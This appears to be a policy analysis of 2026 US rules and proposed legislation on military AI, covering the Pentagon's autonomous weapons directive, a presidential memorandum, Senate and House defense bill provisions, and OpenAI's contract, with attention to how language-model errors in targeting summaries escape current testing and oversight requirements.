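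Their proposal is unclear about whether it covers AI that only gives advice. Their formal definition covers software that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, which excludes a chatbot whose work an officer reviews. But they also say the directive should cover any military AI agent whose actions can lead to a death. That might include the chatbot, and perhaps the program that formats its answer as an intelligence report.

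The directive would help considerably if it did apply, because it requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, further testing after changes, and data sources that staff can audit. But semi-autonomous weapons do not need the approval by three senior officials that most new autonomous weapons require. Even for weapons, the directive requires only that the risk of unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels", without giving a number.

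The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Emil Michael, who holds that post, could, without waiting for Congress, ask for similar thresholds for language models used in targeting.

The directive also defines failure more narrowly than the researchers do. It aims to reduce "unintended engagements", mainly the use of force against people or things that commanders did not intend to attack. In Minab the commanders apparently did intend to hit that building, but had the wrong information about what it was. The rules are less suited to that kind of error than to a weapon that hits something it was not aimed at.

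One broader passage in the directive reproduces the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles, which apply to all the department's AI. The principle on reliability calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. This is close to what supporters of task-by-task testing want, and "lawful operational use" hardly meets that standard. The principles' weakness is enforcement, since government auditors found that projects did not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines.

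Officials sometimes overstate what the directive says. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text does not use that phrase. It asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without further human action. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy under the previous version either.

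### The revision ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered Hegseth on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

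Trump's memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, and defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition could work well for a language model if somebody wrote down what each task required. The memorandum sets no error limit itself, but it orders officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. They may not publish all of them.

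It also tells agencies to make sure no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help accuracy, because a supplier could not quietly replace a model that had passed its tests. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault would need the government's approval before fixing it or switching the model off. The rule also seems hard to reconcile with the "full discretion" that OpenAI said in February it would keep over its own safety software.

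Agencies are now to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The planned revision could also affect OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they stood when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen its limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argued from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this appears to be wrong. The contract's sentence on testing cites the directive by its 2023 date, but its limit on directing autonomous weapons gives no date for the policies it depends on. If Hegseth dropped a requirement for human control, that limit might weaken too.

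### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed proposal is in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill for 2027, which the Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes it as largely supportive of the Pentagon's plans. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Much of the text comes from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted.

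The draft would write the directive's existing review process into law, so Hegseth could no longer change it alone. Systems would have to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control. These controls help when a drone is heading for the wrong target, but they do little about a false summary once an officer has read it and approved the strike.

Two other provisions are more relevant. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of a target, which would answer Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that investigators cannot tell what AI contributed to a strike. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unexpected behavior and near misses. Those reports should include cases like the Chinese ship, if the rule covers chatbots as well as weapons. But the Pentagon would also need to record how often people use the systems so that it can calculate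 an error rate, since ten serious errors would be alarming in 1,000 summaries but might not be in a million.

The committee would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the systems work in realistic conditions. That office has already lost about half its staff, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds. Without more testers, the office could do very little of this checking.

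The draft also includes a proposal by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to study whether AI is weakening essential military skills. The study could show whether analysts are losing the ability to catch a model's mistakes. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Kelly separately added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. The provision would still leave that authority with an officer who had been misled by an AI summary.

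The Senate draft would bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. That is a significant gap for anyone worried about false information, since a person with sole control of the launch could still choose a target from a file containing a model's errors.

The House version is shorter and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, much as Trump has already ordered.

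Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the defense bill in July over the war with Iran. A week later the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending it to the Senate. On 22 October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to include strong protections in the final text. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. That is not unusual, as presidents have signed several recent defense bills in the second half of that month.

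A separate House bill most closely addresses the researchers' concern. It would make commanders verify an AI-generated target using a source other than AI, but it does not appear to have passed either. Such a rule would probably have exposed the false claim about the building beside the missile site, because a drone or a human observer would have seen people there. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because a commander could have checked the target against the military's own non-AI database and found the same outdated entry. A better rule would also require the second source to be recent and independent of the first.
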